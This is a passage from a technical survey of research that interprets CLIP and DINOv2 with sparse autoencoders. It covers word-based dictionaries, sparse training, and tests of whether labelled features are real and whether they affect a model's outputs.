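The same researchers trained an SAE of equal size on layer 11 of DINOv2. They gave it the crash pictures and took the DINOv2 feature that most closely matched the CLIP feature. This feature did not fire reliably for all the pictures, and its own top images from ImageNet did not show crashes. DINOv2 had features for parts of the scene, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but apparently none that covered both photographs and cartoons. They found no country features in DINOv2 either. They concluded that captions lead CLIP to group images that look different but mean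 the same.

The search shows that a few CLIP features have no close match among the individual entries of one DINOv2 dictionary. DINOv2 may still represent accidents, because its dictionary could have split them into several entries that together might separate crashes from other pictures well. The researchers also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by looking at the resulting features, so a different choice might produce different features.

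A more direct test would be to train a linear probe on DINOv2's activations to recognise crashes in photographs, then check whether it also recognises them in cartoons. If it did, the activations would contain information about crashes that applies to both styles, even though the SAE had no separate feature for them.

The researchers also searched in only one direction, starting with impressive features in CLIP and looking for them in DINOv2, so the comparison could only favour CLIP. A search that started with impressive DINOv2 features might have found some that CLIP lacked. The human study by Colin and colleagues gives no consistent evidence that image-only training makes features harder to name in general.

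Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, made the comparison more systematic by training one dictionary for three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the three models at random and encode its activations as a sparse list.
2. Use that same list to reconstruct the activations of all three models, each with its own version of the dictionary.
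3. Add up the three errors, then adjust the chosen model's encoder and dictionary.

Entry 500, say, should then stand for the same thing in every model. To find out how evenly the models use an entry, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it fires in each one and compute

$$\mathrm{FE}=-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of all the firings. An entry that fires equally often in all three models scores 1. One that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores $\ln 2/\ln 3\approx 0.63$, and one that fires in a single model scores 0. Of the 6,144 entries, more than 1,000 scored close to 1. A second group scored around 0.6, and very few scored below 0.2.

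The entries that fired only in DINOv2 concerned geometry: lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, and the top faces of boxes. Some entries that fired only in SigLIP responded both to a thing and to text about it. Among the shared entries, Thasarathan and colleagues found one for objects seen from above. They labelled it using generated images and the photographs that activated it most, so the label needs the same lookalike tests as the "from above" neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues found in CLIP. If the label is right, a model can learn this feature from class labels or from images alone.

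Few entries are specific to one model, partly because of the method. A shared feature helps reconstruct all three models whichever one is picked during training, while a feature found only in DINOv2 helps only when DINOv2 is picked, and then only with DINOv2's own reconstruction. ImageNet also has few images that would activate any features SigLIP has learned for countries or morbidity.

The study also shows how much a dictionary depends on how it was trained. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with separate ones trained on each model, and counted two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Only 26% of the shared entries had a match in DINOv2's own dictionary, 23% in SigLIP's and 38% in the class-label transformer's. An entry can easily be missing from one dictionary and present in another for the same model, which could be true of the accident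 feature.

Even if DINOv2 really has no accident feature, the cause could be its training images rather than the lack of captions. Only a controlled comparison like that of Liu and colleagues can distinguish between these explanations.

### A dictionary made of words

A learned dictionary comes without labels, so a person has to work out what each entry means. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid this step by using words as the dictionary. They took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of the public LAION-400M dataset, after removing near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each of these into a vector. SpLiCE then looks for the smallest set of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the image embedding:

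$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|w\|_0\quad\text{such that}\quad \cos(z,\,Cw)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

Here $z$ is the image embedding, the columns of $C$ are the word vectors, and $\|w\|_0$ is the number of words with a weight above zero. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words per image. They don't allow negative weights, because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. ("Day" has "night", but "tiger" has nothing.)

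SpLiCE writes an image embedding as a sum of word embeddings with positive weights, but this doesn't work on CLIP's raw embeddings. Two images usually have a clearly positive cosine similarity, and so do two captions, but the similarity between an image and a caption is closer to zero. Images and texts therefore occupy separate cones in the shared space, and no such sum of words can reach the image cone. SpLiCE brings the cones together by subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding.

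SpLiCE also assumes that the embedding of a picture of two things is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings of each. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues put two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two original embeddings. The weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mixture. But the cosine similarity between the sum and the real embedding was 0.76, and since $0.76^2\approx 0.58$, the sum accounted for only about 58% of the embedding's squared length.

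SpLiCE's reconstructions have the same weakness. They classify images nearly as well as the original embeddings do, but their cosine similarity to those embeddings is low. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to SpLiCE capturing an image's meaning and leaving out the rest. That explanation depends on what counts as meaning. Their mathematical argument treats camera orientation and lighting as non-semantic properties, which CLIP should ideally ignore, so a feature for a view from above would count as part of what is left out. Zero-shot classification can't show whether the omitted part contains anything important, because the class names are nearly all nouns.

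SpLiCE's vocabulary also contains only short, common terms. "Before and after" has three words, so it cannot be an entry. SpLiCE can label a picture of a crash "accident" if that word is common enough, but it will spread a theme with no short name over several words or miss it. An SAE can give such a theme its own entry, though the person labelling it still has to notice what the images have in common.

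Fixed words make comparisons easier. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses a natural-language dictionary to study how CLIP's text embeddings change when researchers tune the prompts for a task. The entry for "dog" is the same before and after tuning, whereas the features of two separately trained SAEs would have to be matched first. SpLiCE can also describe a whole dataset. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, it showed that "woman" and "swimwear" tend to occur together, because many of the women in the dataset are wearing swimwear. But the method needs a text encoder that shares the image model's embedding space, so it can't be applied directly to DINOv2.

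### Building sparsity into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) made CLIP's own embedding sparse during training instead of analysing it afterwards. They added a ReLU after the final projection of each encoder and made the embedding 72 times wider, from 768 numbers to 55,296. Their method uses no decoder or sparsity penalty.

This is enough because a ReLU leaves no negative numbers, so two vectors can have a similarity of zero only if they have no active entry in common. In an ordinary embedding, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both use both entries, because the positive and negative products cancel out. The contrastive loss pushes mismatched images and captions apart, and with the ReLU it does this by giving them different active entries, which requires many entries. In small trials, the ReLU reduced accuracy at the normal width, and widening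 the embedding helped only in combination with the ReLU.

Qin and colleagues then trained two large sparse models and an ordinary one on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse (0.66% of entries active) | Sparser (0.47% active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six general classification tests, including ImageNet | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
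| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The sparse models classify about as well as the ordinary one but are worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mainly encode the main subject of a picture, while the captions in the matching test often mention several subjects. If so, sparsity may remove some of the detail needed to represent relations between objects. It is also unclear how much sparsity contributes to the classification results, because the wider projection makes the image encoder 14% larger.

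Most features of the sparser model respond to both images and text. When other researchers trained SAEs on the shared space of ordinary CLIP models, most features responded to only one of the two. The separate cones that Bhalla and colleagues describe could be the reason. An SAE is trained to reproduce embeddings as they are, and this training doesn't reward using one entry for both cones. In Sparse CLIP, an image and its caption can be similar only if they share active entries, so the training loss directly rewards features that respond to both.

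Listing the words that activate a feature most is a quick way to label it. Qin and colleagues used 98,619 words. One feature is specific to David Beckham. Another responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. The words alone would have suggested a feature for British cities, so labeling a feature still requires looking at the pictures.

Because they trained the model themselves, the researchers could also follow its features through training. Most already responded to both images and text when training was 1% complete, but what they responded to often changed:

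- The Beckham feature began with goatee beards, then responded to the actor Ryan Gosling, and only later to Beckham. A different feature became the Gosling feature at about the time this one changed.
- The British feature began with British-style houses and gradually widened to other parts of the culture.
- A feature for the footballer Lionel Messi began with sports pictures in general and then narrowed to football.
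- A feature for eye make-up came to respond to the word "conjunctivitis", though it still fires for some pictures of make-up.

In the first two cases, a feature for how something looks seems to have developed into one for a person or a country, as we would expect if captions led the network to connect things that look different. However, these examples are hand-picked, and there was no sparse model trained without captions to compare them with. A feature could also broaden through training on images alone, because British houses and British buses often appear in the same photographs. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings don't carry over directly to ordinary CLIP models.

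### One patch or the whole image

A feature that fires on a patch may also depend on other parts of the image, because attention has mixed in information from them by the later layers. A "dog" feature could respond to a whole dog or just to fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this difference information scope and measure it by shifting the image slightly.

Each SAE feature is scored on the five ImageNet pictures that activate it most. Two crops are cut from each picture, with the second shifted one patch right and one patch down. Most of the picture appears in both crops with identical pixels, and only its surroundings and its position in the frame differ. The feature's activation is then mapped within this shared part of each crop. The score is the distance the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared part.

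The Base model with 16-pixel patches has a 14 by 14 grid of patches, and the two crops share a 13 by 13 area. The diagonal of this area is $13\sqrt{2}\approx 18.4$ patches. A feature that fires on the same piece of fur in both crops scores 0, while one that fires five patches away from that spot in the second crop scores $5/18.4\approx 0.27$. Ro and colleagues set the limit for this model at 0.14, or an average movement of about 2.6 patches. They call features below the limit local and features above it global.

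To see what each group contributes, they subtracted it from the patch vectors and trained a linear probe on what was left:

| CLIP model | Local features | Global features | ImageNet accuracy | Without local | Without global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 17,329 | 7,247 | 74.8% | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| Large | 27,887 | 4,881 | 80.8% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Large, 336-pixel images | 22,323 | 10,445 | 80.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% |

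Removing the global features slightly improved accuracy in all three models. Removing the local features lowered accuracy in the first two models but raised it in the third, so the third model's global features must contain a lot of information about the classes. Labelling every pixel of a scene depended heavily on the local features. Without them, the Base model's score fell from 25.9 to 11.7.

The global features activate mostly on a few patches whose vectors are unusually long. Earlier research found that such patches tend to appear in plain parts of the background and hold little information about their own content but a lot about the whole image. Even a tiny shift of the image changes which patches have these long vectors, which explains why the global features move from patch to patch.

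The examples that Ro and colleagues show suggest that conceptual features tend to be local, though one might expect them to be global because a concept is more than texture. The top images for local features clearly have something in common, while those for global features are more mixed, with only some broadly related. This makes sense for countries. The German feature is conceptual because many different things activate it, but each of them, such as a gate or a flag, occupies a particular part of the image. Similarly, a single skull may be enough to activate a feature for a theme such as morbidity.

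One patch rarely shows whether a picture was taken from above or how many candles are on a cake, so features for viewpoint, sequence and number should depend on the whole image. The score might not classify them as global, however. If a "from above" feature fires equally strongly on every patch of an aerial photograph, the maps from the two crops are identical, so the score is 0 and the feature counts as local. The score measures whether the activation moves, which is only an indirect sign of how much of the picture the feature depends on. A more direct test would keep the patches where a feature fires, replace the rest of the image with another picture, and check whether the feature still fires.

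Ro and colleagues did not sort their features by kind of concept, so the question of viewpoint and number remains open. They found the same division into local and global features in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and a transformer trained on class labels, so the division does not come from training on captions.

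## Testing whether labelled features are real and whether they matter

Calling a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature "accident" implies both that accidents are what activates it and that the model uses it to recognise accidents. Either claim can be true without the other. A feature could respond to crashes but affect no output, or it could affect the outputs for crash pictures only because it detects vehicles at odd angles.

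### Comparison with random features

Most labels for CLIP's features are based on the images that activate each feature most, but these images can look meaningful even when the feature is random. CLIP gives similar vectors to similar images, so if one lighthouse image lies far along a randomly chosen direction, others probably do too, and a person looking at the top images might label the direction "lighthouse". A trained dictionary should therefore give clearer sets of images than a random one.

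In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP's Base model with 32-pixel patches against copies with random weights. They picked features that rarely fire and looked at ImageNet pictures from four points in each feature's range, from the strongest activation down to the 25th percentile. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones. Many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from random features was not always clear.

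The researchers judged the pictures by eye, so we don't know what share of trained features beats a random one. They also did not test layer 11, where the country and accident features were found.

In their language-model experiments, they kept some parts of the SAE random and trained the rest. In one version, every dictionary entry had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The best of these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a concept from a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. Full training had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on the prediction test and 20 of 30 on the editing test. But the gaps are so small that a high score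 alone is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's real features.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real data. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. If CLIP's dictionaries have the same weakness, an SAE trained on ImageNet should be much better at finding a feature for dogs than one for funerals.

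### Scores for single features

Pach and colleagues introduced a monosemanticity score, which is meant to show whether a feature has one meaning. It uses a separate image encoder to measure how similar the images that activate the feature are to each other, and gives more weight to images that activate it strongly.

The score depends on the encoder used to compare the pictures. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between two pictures was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in a vision-language model called BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. With CLIP, even a feature that fires for unrelated pictures would therefore score about 0.5. The same SAEs consistently scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

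Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder. For each pair of images that activate a feature, they count the SAE entries active in both and divide by the number active in at least one. Suppose two photographs of sheep activate "sheep, wool, grass, sky" and "sheep, wool, grass, fence". They share three of five entries, so the pair scores 0.6. An image of a tombstone that activates "death, stone, grass" and one of a skeleton that activates "death, bones, cloth" share one of five entries, so that pair scores 0.2.

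This example also shows that the score can be misleading for conceptual features. A death feature should activate for images that have little else in common, but that variety counts as a sign of mixed meanings under this score. The same objection applies to the score by Pach and colleagues, especially if the encoder mostly measures visual resemblance.

Another test is whether a description of a feature predicts where the feature will fire. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a captioning model to describe each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over an image. A language model takes the captions and activations for five images and generates a possible description of what the feature detects. It then uses this description to predict the activations for ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The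 score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues computed this score for 27 combinations of SAE, vision model (SigLIP, DINOv2 or a standard vision transformer) and dataset. The new score did not correlate clearly with the monosemanticity score, and most of the established measures did not agree with one another in the expected way either. In a study with 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

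The procedure is also poorly suited to conceptual features. The captioning model is instructed to describe only textures, shapes and colours, and it sees one square at a time. A feature that responds to views from above could easily get a low score because the captions never mention the viewpoint.

### Checking features against human annotations

A more direct check is to compare a feature's activations with people's labels for the same images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on the final class token of a Large CLIP model. It uses CUB, which has bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object.

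They treat each entry as simply on or off and measure its agreement with each annotation by the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the entry's activating images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute that activate the entry. Each attribute is matched to the entry with the highest score.

Picking the best of many entries produces good matches by chance. Suppose 10 of 100 images show a striped breast and every entry fires on 10 images at random. An entry that fires on five of the ten striped images has an F1 of 0.5. The chance of at least five hits is about 0.07% for one entry, but 8% for the best of 128 entries and 94% for the best of 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

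They also tested whether several scores drop when an untrained SAE replaces a trained one:

| Score | What it measures | Result for the untrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate an entry | Hardly changes |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | How well entries predict annotated concepts | Hardly changes on birds, drops on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after encoding | Rises |
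| Match with annotations | F1 with human labels | Drops clearly |
| Response to edited images | Whether matched entries change when the attribute does | Drops to nearly zero |

The rise in CKNNA makes sense, because random projections tend to preserve distances and so keep most neighbours together. Despite its result, the monosemanticity score may still help to rank the features within one SAE, since Pach and colleagues designed it for single units and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over a whole dictionary. But a high average is not evidence that the SAE learned anything in training.

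The last row of the table describes the strictest of these tests. An entry can match an annotation because of something that usually accompanies the attribute. For example, the top four images for COCO's "sports ball" all involved tennis, but not all of them showed a ball. To separate the attribute from what accompanies it, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid or spotted breast, or a street scene with or without an umbrella. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

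For each pair, they checked whether the entries matched to the added attribute switched on and whether those matched to the removed attribute switched off. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change over all pairs. If the "spotted" entries switch on in 40 of 100 pairs and off in 5, then $\Delta_{\text{add}}=0.35$. If the "solid" entries switch off in 30 and on in 10, then $\Delta_{\text{rem}}=-0.20$, and the score is 0.55. (For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero.)

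A better match with the annotations did not always mean a better response to the edits. With one common type of SAE, the match on birds kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate dictionary sizes. However, CUB has only a few thousand training images, and some of the larger SAEs seem to have overfitted to them. The advice may not apply to the much larger dictionary with the accident feature, which was trained on far more data.

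Entries matched to attributes the edits were not meant to change still switched in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Some of these switches could come from unwanted changes in the pictures, since people rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

### Concepts split across several entries

A linear probe on CLIP's embeddings recognised the annotated attributes much better than the matched entries did. The information is in the embedding, but the SAE does not collect all of it in single entries. It may split a concept, so that one entry responds to stripes and another to bellies. A general entry may also miss specific cases, as when a "bird" entry does not activate for owls because a separate "owl" entry does.

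Klotz and colleagues handle this by matching an attribute to a small group of entries. Suppose that images 1 to 4 show a striped belly:

| Entry | Images that activate it | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Entry A is the best single match, but the method starts with B because it uses F0.5, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision. It then removes images 1 and 2 and selects C, the entry that best fits the remaining images. Together, B and C match the attribute perfectly. The search stops when adding another entry no longer improves the group's F1.

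For every type of SAE, groups of up to three entries matched the annotations better than single entries did. In one test on birds that allowed up to 20 entries, half of the attributes needed no more than five.

On the bird attributes, grouping helped DINOv2 even more than CLIP. Single DINOv2 entries matched poorly at every dictionary size, but with groups, the best DINOv2 results were slightly better than the best CLIP results. This adds to the doubt about whether DINOv2 lacks CLIP's country and accident features, because Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, searched only for single matching entries. The closest DINOv2 entry to CLIP's Brazil feature fired for pictures of Brazil, but they rejected it because its top ImageNet images showed lamps. It is unknown whether grouping would also help with countries.

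SAEs trained on image patches can also split a concept across space. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the usual loss treats every patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't favour one entry for a whole staircase over several entries that each cover some of its patches. In DINOv2, the resulting activation maps often have holes inside the object.

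Their alternative adds a penalty when neighbouring patches use different entries, and has a separate component for edges and small objects. On artificial data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the features fitted concepts better for all four types of SAE they tried, but the SAEs reconstructed fine detail less exactly. They did not report the same experiment for CLIP, but patch-based SAEs for CLIP use the same kind of loss.

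Experiments that switch features off are harder to interpret when one concept is split across several features. If three features share the concept of a crash, switching off one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

### Objects, emotions and actions

The most positive evidence on whether SAE entries track concepts comes from Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*. They trained an SAE on the patch vectors of a Large CLIP model, using ImageNet pictures, and tested it on six other annotated datasets. For each annotated class, they used the training images to find the entry that best predicted it and to set a threshold, then measured F1 on the test images. For comparison, a captioning model called LLaVA-NeXT described each image, and a language model decided whether the caption implied the class:

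| Type of concept | F1 from captions | F1 from one SAE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Textures | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Backgrounds | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Facial attributes | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Emotions | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Testing on new images rules out most coincidental matches. The comparison with captions is less informative because it favours the SAE. Labelled examples helped to choose the SAE entry, while the captioning model had no information about which property mattered and may have left it out. An untrained dictionary with entries chosen the same way would be a better baseline.

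The rows are also hard to compare because F1 depends on how common a class is. If a share $p$ of the images belongs to the class, answering "yes" for every image gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.67 for a background that appears in half the pictures, 0.25 for one of seven equally common emotions and 0.05 for one of 40 equally common actions. Actions and backgrounds both score 0.78, but this is a far better result for actions.

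The action and emotion rows are the closest to conceptual features, but neither shows whether the entries respond to meaning. An entry could identify "riding a horse" by detecting the horse and "playing the guitar" by detecting the guitar. Images of people standing next to horses or carrying guitars could test this. The emotions dataset consists of faces, so a good entry for happiness might just detect smiles. It would not need to respond to written words or drawings, unlike the emotion neurons that Goh and colleagues found.

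Choi and Lim start with a class and test whether some dictionary entry predicts it, whereas most labelling starts with an entry and looks for a concept that describes it. Their experiment shows that CLIP's dictionary contains a usable entry for many concepts, but it does not show that a label like "accident", which a person gave to an entry after seeing its top images, is correct.

### Editing a feature and watching the output

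To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, one has to change it. Stevens and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. Encode the activation vector $x$ as a list of SAE entries $h$, and decode the list to get an approximate copy $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the error $e=x-\hat{x}$.
3. Change one number in the list, for instance by setting it to zero.
4. Decode the changed list.
5. Add the error $e$ back to the result.
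6. Pass the edited vector on through the rest of the system and compare the output with the original one.

The fifth step matters because the SAE's copy is never perfect. Without it, a change in the output could come from the detail that the SAE lost. With it, everything except the chosen feature cancels out, and the edited vector is

$$x'=x+(h'_j-h_j)\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of entry $j$, and $h_j$ and $h'_j$ are its old and new values. Take again the vector (2.6, 0.9, 0.1), which the SAE copied as (2.6, 0.8, 0) from 2.0 of "flag" and 1.0 of "football". The error is (0, 0.1, 0.1). Switching off "flag" leaves only the football part, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and adding back the error gives (0.6, 0.9, 0.1). Only the flag's contribution has gone.

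Stevens and colleagues tested a feature on a photograph of a blue jay. When they selected the bird's wing, the sparse autoencoder returned a feature whose top images showed blue feathers. When they suppressed that feature in CLIP's activations, a linear classifier's prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

If the classifier reads the edited vector directly, removing a feature subtracts its contribution from each class score. Suppose that "blue jay" scores 6.0 and "nutcracker" scores 4.5, and that the blue feature contributes 3.0 to the first score and 0.2 to the second. Removing the feature lowers the scores to 3.0 and 4.3, so the prediction switches to "nutcracker".

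The new answer fits the label well, but a feature for "blue jay wing" could have produced the same result. Suppressing the feature in pictures of other blue birds could help distinguish the two possibilities. If the feature represents blue feathers, the classifier should start to confuse those birds with duller species too.

The other main example uses DINOv2. The researchers trained a linear classifier to label every patch of a scene, then suppressed a "sand" feature in all the patches of a beach picture. The classifier relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water" and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the edit is selective, at least in that picture. But both examples are hand-picked, with no success rate over many images and no comparison with edits of the same size in random directions.

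Filus and Pokuciński measured the effect of deletion more systematically. They trained a classifier to recognise 100 ImageNet classes from SAE entries alone, then set the most important entries for a class to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, the classifier lost more accuracy when the SAE's entries were more coherent by the overlap score. The correlation was 0.78 when one entry was removed and 0.86 when four were removed, but it was no longer significant for 16 or more. Because the deletions changed only the classifier's inputs, they show which entries the classifier relies on, but not whether CLIP uses those entries to match images with captions.

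Choi and Lim change the image instead of the activations. They black out either the region where a feature fires or everything outside it, then use CLIP's own matching score to measure how well the image still matches the class name. Suppose a picture of a sea turtle scores 0.30 against its class name, 0.20 with the shell blacked out, and 0.27 with only the shell visible. The shell's necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, and the average of the two is 1.2. Features with unusually high averages count as essential to the class, and the others as context.

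Blacking out part of an image suits a feature with a clear location. But blacking out a tombstone removes the grey stone, the inscription and any suggestion of death together, so it cannot show which of these mattered. Editing the activations can remove one and keep the others.

### Removing attention heads

The clearest practical result of an intervention on CLIP comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, who removed the contributions of attention heads labelled with sentences about locations. They tested the change on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A model that relies on the background will mistake a duck in a forest for a land bird, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. In a Large model, it rose from 48%, about what guessing would give, to 73%.

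This test could have contradicted the labels, because removing the heads would have made the model worse if they had carried information about the birds' shapes. CLIP classified the birds zero-shot, so the result does not depend on a newly trained classifier. But the improvement shows only that the heads contribute information about backgrounds, because removing a head that detects water and trees would have helped just as much as removing one that detects geographic location.

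Other labelled heads have been less useful. Removing the heads that Yasser and colleagues associated with gender hardly affected CLIP's gender bias. The model may spread information about gender over many components but concentrate information about backgrounds in a few. Alternatively, the method for choosing heads may have worked better for backgrounds than for gender.

### What a test of a morbidity feature would need

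Hardly any of these tests involve abstract features. The annotations describe birds' colours, shapes and patterns, or everyday objects. The edits involve blue feathers and sand, and the Waterbirds experiment involves backgrounds. The closest exceptions are the emotions and actions in *ConceptScope*, the location heads that Madasu and colleagues switched off to make CLIP worse at recognising countries, and the emotion neurons that Goh and colleagues activated on a blank image. None of these studies tested a feature for a theme such as death.

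This is partly a matter of convenience. Datasets with bird attributes and object labels already exist, and an image generator can remove an umbrella without changing the rest of the street. A similar test of the neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues labelled "morbidity" would involve making a picture less morbid while leaving everything else the same, which is much harder.

A test of a neuron labelled "death" would begin with new images, chosen by people who have not seen the neuron's top pictures. If those pictures showed skulls, zombies and bloody weapons, the new ones should include subjects that look quite different, such as a hearse, an obituary page or a roadside wreath. These should activate the neuron if it represents death in general. If it responds only to skulls and blood, a narrower label would be better.

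The test also needs pictures that resemble morbid ones but aren't morbid, such as milestones instead of tombstones, a wooden chest instead of a coffin, and tomato sauce instead of blood. It should include ordinary pictures in realistic proportions too. Suppose a neuron fires for 90% of morbid pictures and 1% of others. In a test set with equal numbers of both, 99% of the pictures that activate it are morbid. If only one picture in 1,000 is morbid, the share falls to 8%, and "morbidity" would be a poor description of what usually activates the neuron. The same images should also be used to test random directions and an untrained dictionary, with the best-matching direction chosen on separate images, to show how much of the result requires no training.

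Finally, the researchers would have to write down what an edit should do before they make it:

| Picture | Edit | Predicted effect on CLIP's matches |
|---|---|---|
| A graveyard | Switch the neuron off | "A place of mourning" falls, "stones on grass" stays about the same |
| White flowers | Raise the neuron's activation | "Flowers for a funeral" gains on "flowers for a wedding" |
| Milestones by a road | Switch the neuron off | Almost nothing changes |

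The flowers are the hardest case to explain if the neuron simply represents skulls or horror films. Such a neuron should do little to separate a funeral from a wedding, since neither caption mentions anything frightening. Changes of the same size in random directions would show whether any disturbance could have had this effect. If switching off the neuron doesn't affect the graveyard result, the researchers should repeat the edit with the other neurons or SAE entries that respond to death, because the model may have split the theme between them.

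## Number, physical state and historical time as directions in the embedding

A feature for dirt should respond to a dirty carpet as well as to a dirty kitchen. A similar test applies to embeddings. If a model treats becoming dirty as the same change in both cases, the step from the clean embedding to the dirty one should point in the same direction for carpets and for kitchens.

### Concepts as directions

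The idea that a change of concept corresponds to a fixed direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. It comes from research on language, where the vector from "king" to "queen" turned out to be roughly parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it:

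- All pairs that differ only in the concept differ along the same line.
- A linear probe can read the concept from the vector.
- Adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves others alone.

The second claim can hold without the first. If most photographs of dirty rooms were dark, a probe for dirt would partly measure darkness and might fail on a well-lit dirty carpet. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support the others.

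Shared directions suit CLIP's zero-shot classification, which compares every picture, whatever it shows, with the same text vector for "dirty". In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a model needs to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person on top of a cat. They proved that, under ideal conditions, the embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changes in different concepts must move it in directions at right angles to each other. The conditions are that linear classifiers get every combination right and give the same probabilities whichever suitable part of the data they learn from. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models had this structure only in part, and those with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

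### Measuring a shared direction

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran the most direct test in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, which covers 46 image encoders and ten changes of concept, including 2 to 3, clean to dirty, and young to old. They collected several visual forms, or regimes, of each concept. The number three, for example, appeared as dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres.

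Ideally, one would compare two pictures that differ only in number. But a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in slant and stroke width. The researchers therefore took equally many pictures of each number from one regime and paired them so that the total distance between paired embeddings was as small as possible. Subtracting the embeddings in pair $k$ gives a difference vector $\Delta_k$. The direction consistency of a regime $S$ with $n$ pairs is

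$$\mathrm{DC}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta_k,\ \hat v_{-k}\big)$$

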